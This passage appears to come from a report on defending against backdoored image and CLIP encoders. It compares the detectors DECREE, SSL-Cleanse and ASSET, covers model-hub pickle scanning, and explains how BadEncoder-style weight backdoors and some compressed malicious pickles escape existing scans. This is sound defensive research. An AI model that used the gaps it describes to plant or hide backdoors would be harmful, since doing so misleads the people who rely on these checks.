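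A hub could also set DECREE's threshold separately for each type of encoder, using trusted clean examples. Feng and colleagues found that DECREE's AUC was 0.998 over all encoders, 0.999 within the CIFAR-10 group and 1.000 within the ImageNet and CLIP groups. The improvement is small, but the choice of threshold matters more when nearly all uploads are clean.

There seems to be no public record of a model hub testing uploaded encoders with DECREE, SSL-Cleanse or anything similar. The documented checks look for malicious code in model files. Many models come in Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. *Models Are Codes* (2024) notes that Hugging Face, a large hub, has its own scanner for such files. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still warns that people who download models from public sources have little protection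 against malicious files.

Protect AI, a security company, works with Hugging Face on these checks. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes new tests for files that write to the computer or run suspicious code when loaded. Another test looks for an "architectural backdoor" in TensorFlow models, meaning one built into the network's structure. This test is the closest of these to backdoor detection, but it would miss BadEncoder, which changes an encoder's weights and not its structure.

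File scans also miss some malicious models. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, the security company ReversingLabs found two that had got past the Picklescan tool, probably because of an unusual compression format. A file scan is still worth doing before a backdoor scan, because DECREE and SSL-Cleanse have to load the encoder, and loading it could run any malicious code in the file.

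Feng and colleagues acknowledge funding from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. This public funding helped to develop a detector, but it does not mean that anyone uses the detector to screen the encoders people download.

### A laboratory that trains on scraped data

A laboratory with the complete training set can use ASSET to filter the data before training its final encoder. ASSET requires clean images that represent the training data, and these are hard to obtain for a varied web collection. For image-text data, the outlier scores that Huang and colleagues tested don't require clean images.

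False alarms matter less here because each one removes only one clean image. If an attacker has poisoned 100 of a million images, and ASSET has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.5%, it would flag 95 poisoned images and about 5,000 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images would be poisoned. Losing 5,000 clean images would hardly affect the encoder unless they were concentrated in a few rare categories. The assumed TPR and FPR are optimistic for such a rare attack, since ASSET's tests on unlabelled data used far higher poisoning rates.

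By the same calculation, ASSET would flag about 5,000 images even if nobody had poisoned the data, so flagged images are poor evidence of an attack.

A web collection could also contain poison from several attackers. Pan and colleagues tested this in supervised training by planting four backdoors in CIFAR-10, each with its own target class. ASSET found between 86.8% and 100% of the poisoned images for each attack, with a false positive rate of 0.36%. They did not repeat the test without labels.

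After filtering, the laboratory has two encoders: the feature extractor trained on all the data and the final encoder trained on what remains. It can scan both with DECREE and SSL-Cleanse with little extra work. If a scanner flags the feature extractor but not the final encoder, the filter has probably removed a working backdoor. If it flags both, poisoned images may remain in the training set, or the scanner may be reacting to an ordinary feature of the data.
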